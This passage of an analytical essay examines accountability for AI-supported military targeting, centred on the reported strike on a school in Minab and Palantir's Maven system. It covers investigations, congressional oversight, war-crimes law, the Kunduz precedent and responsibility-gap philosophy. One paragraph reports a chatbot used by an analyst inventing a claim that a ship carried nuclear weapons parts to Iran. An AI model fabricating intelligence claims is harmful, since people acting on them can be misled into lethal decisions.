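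By September the account had changed. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven. Staff entered the site into the system with other candidate targets, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, although it is unclear why.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The officials in March explained that people had made the error in the database, and those in September explained why nobody caught it. Some colleagues failed to check it because the software had raised no alarm, which is an error of omission of the kind described in the previous section. The alerts CNN described may also have appeared in one program while staff worked in another, in which case some users could have been waiting for a warning that had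 already appeared elsewhere.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence. Since the strike, it has added features that look for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target, and they have reportedly caught some anomalies. These features show that such a check was possible, but not that anyone had asked Palantir for it before the war.

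Nobody outside the investigation yet knows what Maven displayed for this site, whether Claude summarised or ranked any of the material, or whether the school would have been on the first day's list without the software.

### What would have exposed the error

An explanation of the model would probably not have helped, because it would not have corrected the data the model used. Suppose Maven had accurately listed the reasons for its recommendation, for example that the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, that it was close to the strait and that its position was fixed. The first reason was false but matched the database, and the other two were true. A commander reading them would have felt more confident.

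A few simple items would have helped more, starting with a verification date beside the approve button. The 2019 note would also have appeared if both systems had filed it under the site's number. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Looking up 1,000 targets on a public map for five minutes each takes 83 hours, or one working day for about ten people.

The reported alerts show that displaying a warning is not always enough, because commanders apparently had one and overrode it. The software could have required a name and a written reason for each override. An officer might hesitate to enter "expediency" as the reason for overriding a warning about a building that nobody had checked for years. If the officer entered it anyway, investigators could learn from the record who had overridden the warning and why, without relying on anonymous sources.

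Other AI errors call for a different record. Torpey describes an incident in which a chatbot used by a special operations analyst invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Checking the dates in the database would not have caught the error, but a record linking every claim to a source document would have, because no such document existed.

### The unpublished investigation

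US forces normally assess a strike in three stages. The first two, finished within a week, indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant intelligence. According to Cohen's sources, nobody had ordered this stage as of early July, which they called unprecedented for a strike of such importance. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage because the case needed a more thorough inquiry.

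The sources suspect a different motive. In 2025, a third-stage assessment by the DIA contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. This gives analysts a reason to be wary of writing down unwelcome findings, whether or not it influenced the Minab inquiry.

A general from outside Central Command led the independent investigation and submitted findings in April. Central Command then kept the findings for further examination, and only a handful of officers could read the interviews with people involved in the strike. Commanders who were still attacking targets in Iran might have used that information to avoid repeating the mistake. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

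In mid-October, Crust News and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News, citing Bloomberg, said the report blames flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI. The report does not appear to have been released by early December.

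The UN mission published its own findings in September. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and that the school building was the intended point of impact rather than hit by a stray missile. The US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The findings are not legally binding, but courts could use them later.

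### Inspectors general, Congress, courts and the press

Each US department has an inspector general, who can examine classified files and reports to both Congress and the head of the department. The Pentagon's inspector general has the access needed to investigate a case like Minab. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in May 2026 the office began to examine whether forces had followed the established targeting framework in their attacks on boats, a separate campaign. The same method would suit AI-supported strikes. But the law lets the defence secretary stop an inquiry into operational plans or intelligence on national security grounds, although Congress must then be told. The president also appoints the inspector general and can dismiss them, and President Trump dismissed the previous one in January 2025.

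Members of Congress have repeatedly asked about Minab. In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to ask what part Maven had played, and by late September the Pentagon had not publicly answered. In July, lawmakers again demanded the Pentagon's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account, and Mike Rounds, a Republican on both the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, said Congress had not received enough information.

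Congress has more leverage when it withholds money than when it sends letters. A Senate defence bill would withhold much of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he submits "unredacted civilian harm investigations", including the one on Minab, according to a report carried by WOKV. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee would require an account of that budget every 30 days until the material arrives. Neither measure would require the Pentagon to keep better records, so even an unredacted report would not show what was on the screen during a strike if that was not recorded.

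In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for a hearing on how US forces tell civilians from combatants, including the part AI plays. At the hearing Oliverio reported, on 16 September, witnesses questioned the value of human approval. They had no published Pentagon report to draw on, and Bloomberg's account of overreliance on Maven did not appear until two days later. Members could therefore discuss the general risk but had little evidence to test it against.

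American courts rarely examine the evidence behind a military strike. In 1998, US missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons. The owner sued, arguing that the intelligence was wrong. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because it considered the choice of a foreign target to be a political question, which judges cannot review. Families from Minab would face the same obstacle if they sued the government, whatever the record contains.

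The state secrets privilege is another barrier. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three men killed in the crash of a military aircraft asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that the report would reveal secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little, if anything, about the equipment. Judges can avoid that mistake by reading the disputed document in private, and many now do.

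Most of what the public knows about Minab has therefore come from the press. Reporters compared satellite images, identified the missile and found officials who would talk. But anonymous officials choose what to reveal, and may want to protect their own agency or blame a supplier. A reader of the coverage in March would have concluded that AI had nothing to do with the strike, and by September that it was one of three main causes. Documents are better evidence than anonymous accounts. In 2021, the New York Times published more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian deaths, obtained through requests and lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act. Journalists could look for patterns across those strikes because the military had written an assessment of each one.

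### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, describes the wider problem as one black box inside another. The outer box is the secrecy around national security decisions, and the inner one is AI whose outputs even its users cannot explain. An overseer with a security clearance can ordinarily get past the secrecy by reading the file and questioning the officials. But those officials may not know why an AI system made its recommendation, so the overseer may still not learn the reasons. Deeks worries that agencies will then be less able to show that they act lawfully and competently, to justify their choices, and to answer for mistakes.

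Deeks's main proposal for Congress is a statute, modeled on the law on covert action, that would require high-level approval and notice to Congress for the riskiest uses of AI. For a covert operation, the president must sign a written finding that it is necessary and must notify the intelligence committees. Deeks also wants more technical expertise in Congress, and wants lawyers and inspectors inside the agencies to get involved while engineers are still designing a system. Checks could also come from technology companies, which can set conditions on the use of their models, and from allies, which can refuse to share intelligence with a system they don't trust.

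The covert action model works for a small number of separate operations, but Maven has over 100,000 users and supports thousands of decisions. Presidential approval of the whole platform would not have revealed that one entry was out of date. Notifying committees would still have helped, because if they had known how the system worked, they could have asked before the war what happened to targets with old data. Suppliers can also set conditions, but Anthropic's case shows that the Pentagon can replace a company whose conditions it dislikes.

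At Minab, official secrecy (the outer box) seems to have mattered more than the opacity of AI (the inner box). One of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, and that it was "obviously old info". They did not have to interpret a neural network to find the cause, but they still have not released the official account. Opacity could matter more in a case where a language model was used to assess conflicting reports, since even a candid officer might be unable to explain why its output favored one of them.

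### Reviewing secret decisions

There are good reasons to keep parts of a decision record secret. A satellite picture reveals how much detail the satellite can capture, and an enemy who learns that a call was intercepted can stop using that phone. An enemy who knows a detector's threshold, or knows that branches cause it to make errors, can hide vehicles more effectively. Witnesses may also speak more freely to investigators if their statements stay private.

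These reasons justify withholding particular items, often for a limited time. They do not obviously justify withholding the fact that nobody had verified a building's use for years, and Iran knows where the school was. Cohen's sources also say that the Pentagon and Central Command have restricted basic facts and planning details using classification powers normally meant for highly sensitive information. Such secrecy can hide mistakes from the colleagues who need to learn from them.

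Several arrangements already let outsiders review secrets without publishing them. The US court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance sits in private, and since 2015 it has been able to call on outside lawyers and technical experts with clearances, who can challenge the government's case. In Britain, senior judges review warrants for the most intrusive surveillance, and a panel of technical experts advises them. Neither system covers military targets, and a judge could not approve 1,000 strikes in a day. But cleared experts could examine a targeting system before a war and review its records afterwards.

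A closed audit is probably the most practical option. Auditors with clearances would draw strike records at random, check them against the fingerprints held outside the chain of command, and count how often an approver had overridden a warning about old data. They would not need to read every record, because if approvers had overridden such warnings in 5% of strikes, a random sample of 60 would include at least one case about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). Estimating the share accurately would take a few hundred records.

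The auditors could then keep the files secret and publish the share, for example that "approvers overrode an age warning in 12% of strikes." That figure would not identify any source, sensor or site, but Congress could use it to judge whether a case like Minab was an exception. The auditors would have to choose the sample themselves, because if the command chose which files they saw, they could do little more than confirm that those files were in order.

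## Who is responsible when an AI-supported decision goes wrong

A decision record can show what each person did, but the law determines what they are responsible for. Just Security's analysis of the strike on the school in Minab separates three questions that public debate often merges: whether an attack broke the law of war, whether it was a war crime, and whether a particular person is guilty of it. An attack can be unlawful without anyone being guilty of a crime, and this was true before AI was used in targeting.

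### A hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). MSF counted 42 dead. The crew was looking for a Taliban-controlled compound about 400 metres away, and the hospital roughly matched the description they had. The official account does not mention AI.

According to US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz*, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had given American officials the hospital's correct coordinates. The hospital was on the military's list of sites it must not attack, but the aircrew had no ready access to that list in flight. They began firing at about 2:08 am. MSF staff started to alert American officials at 2:19, but the message had to pass through several headquarters, and the attack stopped only at about 2:38.

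Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the investigation. Their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses and gathered over 3,000 pages of evidence, and CENTCOM (2016) released a redacted report less than seven months after the strike. The report attributed the strike to human errors combined with equipment and procedural failures, and acknowledged that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) quotes the report's finding that the hospital "should have been presumed to be a civilian compound".

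Commanders disciplined 16 people, including a general, over the attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital. One officer lost a command, seven people received letters of reprimand, six went to counselling and two to retraining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016). Nobody faced a criminal charge. CENTCOM said the term "war crimes" usually applies to intentional acts, and that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital.

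This explains why there was no war crimes charge, but not why there was no charge at all. Just Security's *Recklessness, War Crimes, and the Kunduz Hospital Bombing* points out that some offences in American military law, such as manslaughter and dereliction of duty, require only culpable negligence. The commanders considered the errors unintentional, took the equipment failures into account, and chose administrative measures instead. Just Security's *US Government Concludes no “War Crimes” in Kunduz Strike* criticised the report for not examining whether the errors amounted to recklessness. MSF's president, quoted by Common Dreams (2016), called the findings "an admission of an uncontrolled military operation". Still, the public got an official account and an admission of unlawful conduct, which the families in Minab have not had.

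### What the law requires someone to have known

| Who | Legal basis | What a court or tribunal looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, or commander who orders an attack | War crime of attacking civilians or civilian objects | Intent and knowledge; some tribunals have accepted recklessness |
| Commander of forces that commit a crime | Rome Statute, Article 28 | Knew or should have known of the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it |
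| Member of the US armed forces | Dereliction of duty | Knew or should have known of a duty, and neglected it |
| State | Internationally wrongful act | A breach of the state's obligations, whether or not any individual is guilty |
| Developer or contractor | Product liability | A defect; in some US cases, also which dangers the supplier knew about |

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Commentators and one ICC chamber take this to mean near certainty. In the *Blaškić* case, the Yugoslav tribunal required a person giving an order to know only of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime would result. *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (Opinio Juris, 2016) explains that some lawyers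 trained in civil law systems define "intentionally" more broadly than their common law colleagues. *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* (Cox, 2020) argues that recklessness should not be enough for a war crime.

Suppose an operator approves a strike on a lorry that a model labelled "missile launcher", and the lorry turns out to be a water tanker. An operator who believed the label did not know that the target was civilian. Knowing that one such label in ten is wrong changes little under the Rome Statute, because a 10% chance is far below the near certainty that the Statute requires.

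The position of an officer who sets the cut-off score for 1,000 targets is less clear. If each recommendation independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 1,000 are right is practically zero (0.9^1000), so the officer is almost certain that some are wrong without knowing which. A prosecutor could argue that this is enough knowledge. The defence would answer that anyone who plans a long campaign expects mistakes, and that expecting them is not directing an attack at civilians. That answer is convincing if staff check each target as well as they can, but much less so if the officer knew the error rate and told them to skip checks they had time to make.

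An opaque output helps the defence, since defendants can say that nothing on the screen gave them a reason for doubt. But prosecutors have to prove what a person knew, which does not require explaining what happened inside the network. They can use warnings, test results and records of when someone opened a file. Opacity is a greater obstacle when the question is what the person should have foreseen, because a court can hardly expect an operator to have predicted a type of mistake that even the supplier could not have predicted.

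Lawyers disagree about how this applies to Minab. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo finds it hard to believe that the planners did not at least accept the risk. Just Security's analysis concludes that an error from an outdated database entry falls well short of intent. Neither discusses the reported alerts to staff to reverify old intelligence. Those alerts would strengthen a case for recklessness but would probably not satisfy the Rome Statute, because knowing that an entry is old does not mean knowing that the building is a school.

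According to Just Security, dereliction of duty is the more realistic charge. The software's opacity is hardly an obstacle to that charge, because failing to look at a current image is neglect however the software works. But the prosecutor must identify a duty that applied to the accused. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, finds no standard in published Australian doctrine for commanders who approve AI-recommended strikes. Without one, an officer can argue that trusting the software was normal procedure.

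### Commanders and their subordinates

Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, military commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Just Security's analysis of Minab instead requires that the commander "consciously disregarded" clear information, but the treaty reserves that wording for superiors who are not military commanders, as University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)* shows. The test for military commanders would be easier to meet, although neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC.

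The Yugoslav tribunal asked whether a superior had information that should have prompted further inquiries, according to judgments collected by the Case Matrix Network. By analogy, a commander who has read that a model often mislabels water tankers as launchers has reason to ask how staff check its labels.

However, Article 28 applies only if a subordinate commits a crime. An operator who honestly believed a false label has probably committed no war crime, in which case the commander is not liable under Article 28. The software's error doesn't make the commander liable either, because software is not legally a subordinate. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that courts close this gap by treating AI decision support systems as "digital subordinates". But software has no intent, so judges would have to decide what counts as a crime by software.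 They might also convict a commander over a software error when the same honest mistake by a human analyst would not have led to a conviction.

### The state and the supplier

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. If they break international law, it must make reparation, for example by paying compensation. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual first. According to *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022), military AI poses problems for individual responsibility but raises no unique issues for state responsibility.

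The rules differ on what a state's forces must have known to breach them. Just Security describes distinction as an objective duty, under which the target must actually be a military objective. The United States considers a reasonable, good-faith belief sufficient, so what people knew matters under its view. The duty to verify depends on what they could feasibly have found out. The AI system's opacity is a weak excuse under this duty if the answer was in the government's own files, as the analyst's 2019 note about the school was.

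Enforcing this responsibility is harder than establishing it. Victims of war usually cannot sue a state in an international court, and one state can sue another only if both have accepted the court's jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

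Suing the company that made the software avoids the need to prove intent. An article on the website Rethinking SLIC notes, though, that a weapon which keeps learning may develop behaviour that its producer could not have foreseen. American military suppliers have further defences. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot had drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

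- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment met them;
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

An AI company may find the first condition difficult to meet, because no official specifies the weights of a neural network. The third gives companies an incentive to test their models less, since they would then know of fewer dangers to disclose.

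The families of the airliner's passengers also sued the US government and companies that helped build the Vincennes's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims because American law bars claims that arise from combat in wartime. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protects contractors. Even without this protection, the families in Minab would struggle to show that Maven was defective if it only repeated what the government's database contained.

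### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that AI can leave nobody responsible, even morally. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reasons as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual transfers control from the maker to the user. The user is responsible if the machine works as described, and the maker if it does not.
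3. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be justly held responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

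Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons and adds a premise about war. Fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, because this is the least respect owed to the people killed and their relatives. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and considers who could be responsible:

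- The programmers are not, if they warned the buyer of the risk or if the weapon has learned to act in ways they could not predict. Parents are likewise not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commander took a risk, as with long-range artillery. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander did not control the choice.
- The machine cannot be responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

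Since nobody is left, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

Matthias's third premise applies to only some military AI. A detector whose weights change only when a new version is released does not learn in use. Nobody can predict its output for every image, but testers can measure how often it is wrong and in what conditions. Anyone with those results can decide how much error to accept, but cannot control which errors occur.

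Other philosophers reply that whoever deploys a system accepts its risks. Schieman grants that people who release lethal robots are in an obvious sense responsible for what the robots do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can resolve the problem. Sparrow objects that commanders would sometimes take the blame for events they could not control. Blaming them for the decision to deploy the system, rather than for each death, avoids this. But that decision is usually a lesser wrong, and it may not be wrong at all if the commander had the system thoroughly tested and the error was still unforeseeable.

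The gap is also older than AI. Matthias concedes that if a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. Crootof writes in *War Torts* (2022) that the law of armed conflict has "a built-in accountability gap", because nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm to civilians. AI could still make the gap worse. Sparrow accepts that blameless accidents happen in war, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. Software that helps a force attack ten times as many targets could produce ten times as many blameless mistakes, even if it is as accurate as people.

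Preventing deaths may matter more than finding someone to blame. After Kunduz, the American commander in Afghanistan ordered extra training for over 9,000 people, and the list of protected sites is now loaded into aircraft systems before take-off. These changes address the cause more directly than a prison sentence would have. If a system halved the number of civilians killed, banning it because nobody is to blame for the remaining deaths would lead to more deaths. But people are likely to check more carefully when they may have to answer for the result. Safeguards, such as the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, are also easier to cut when nobody is responsible for keeping them.

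### When a person still approves

Sparrow's argument is weaker for decision support, because a person makes the final choice. Matthias considers a similar solution for software that diagnoses lung cancer, in which an expert verifies each result and takes responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this only because the software is meant for places without experts, an objection that doesn't apply to a headquarters with analysts.

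Sparrow thinks a version of the problem remains if people rely heavily on information from AI. For example, a fighter pilot may have only seconds to react to an icon that marks another aircraft as hostile. If the icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the result.

Responsibility depends on what the person could have checked. A reviewer who had ten minutes and a second image but did not open that image is responsible in the ordinary way. If the reviewer had 20 seconds and only the label, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that limit. Wood and Rebera similarly argue that AI can redistribute responsibility but never eliminate it. They add that the default should be not to deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters.

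Responsibility for an AI-supported decision is hard to assign, usually because many people each control a small part of the process. One person maintains the database, another sets the threshold and a third approves the strike. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that errors in war tend to come from linked human and machine mistakes, so accountability should cover the whole system. But a criminal court can convict only individuals, and perhaps none of the people involved knew enough to be guilty. The same problem arose in Kunduz, where the people who had the hospital's coordinates were not the ones firing.

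### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is spread out like this, the person closest to the accident may take most of the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the human operator absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation is protected.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error, although managers had ignored a recurring fault and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. The operators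 did make the accident worse, but Elish argues that they got more of the blame than their control over the plant justified.

Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone, so she was at fault. But Uber had given her the job of watching for hours for a failure that rarely came, which people do badly.

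The Cove's article describes a commander in a similar position. An ally's model recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. If the strike kills civilians, the record will show that the commander approved it and when, but it may not name the people who accepted the model into service or designed a process that allows only 90 seconds.

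The Pentagon's position that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command is fair only if investigators also look further up the chain. They should establish what the person who approved the strike could have found out in the time available. This also prevents officers who had time to check from escaping blame by pointing to the software.

### Proposals to close the gap

If the strike on the water tanker kills its driver, and everyone involved acted reasonably on the evidence they had, the driver's family can at present usually hope only for a voluntary payment. After the US airstrike on the hospital in Kunduz, US forces made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families, and the Pentagon approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

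*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) proposes making states strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war caused by autonomous weapons. Crootof argues that nobody can or should be criminally liable unless a human acted wilfully. If states extended strict liability to decision support, the driver's family would have to show that the strike hit a civilian target, but not what anyone knew or how the model worked. This would remove most of the difficulty that opacity adds to proving a claim. However, if a reasonable mistake does not count as a violation, which is the United States' position, the family would still get nothing.

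Crootof's 2022 proposal would make states pay for harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts, whether or not AI was involved. In *Implementing War Torts* (2023), Crootof prefers a permanent system over a separate body for each war, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, because such bodies help only particular and politically popular groups.

The main objection to strict liability is its effect on how wars are fought. Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, expects liability without fault for incidental harm to disrupt the balance of interests in the law of war. For example, a force that hides among civilians would gain if its enemy had to pay for every civilian it harmed. A rich state might simply pay and carry on as before. States would also have to agree to the system. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that their near-blanket immunity from such claims rests on policy rather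 than legal doctrine. If so, governments could give it up, but they have little incentive to.

A country could set up a compensation scheme without waiting for a treaty. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* proposes one modelled on an American programme from the Second World War, which requires employers or the government to compensate civilian contractors for death and injury from war hazards. Payment would not depend on fault, so families would not need access to secret files. But the state could then compensate every family in Minab without anyone finding out what went wrong, leaving the same kind of outdated entry in the database.

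Naming a responsible officer for each stage would bring the family no money, but investigators would know whose duty it was to check the age of the data, test each version of the model or set the threshold. The Cove's article suggests a version of this, in which a second officer approves the riskier strikes that AI recommends and a record is kept of the model, its score and the checks. Written duties would also make a dereliction charge easier to prove. However, armed forces might give these duties to junior officers who cannot delay a strike, and so choose in advance who will take the blame. To prevent this, each named officer would need the authority to stop a target from going forward.

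Governments could also allow war crimes convictions for recklessness or negligence. Just Security's article on Kunduz warns that soldiers would see too broad a standard as illegitimate, and that victims would struggle to believe in one that was too narrow. A prosecutor would still have to prove what an individual knew or should have known, which is difficult when knowledge is spread across several offices.

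Compensation and named duties would work better together than separately. Each payment could trigger an inquiry into which check had failed and which officer was responsible for that check. Families would then be paid without having to wait for the inquiry, and the state could not avoid an inquiry by paying them.
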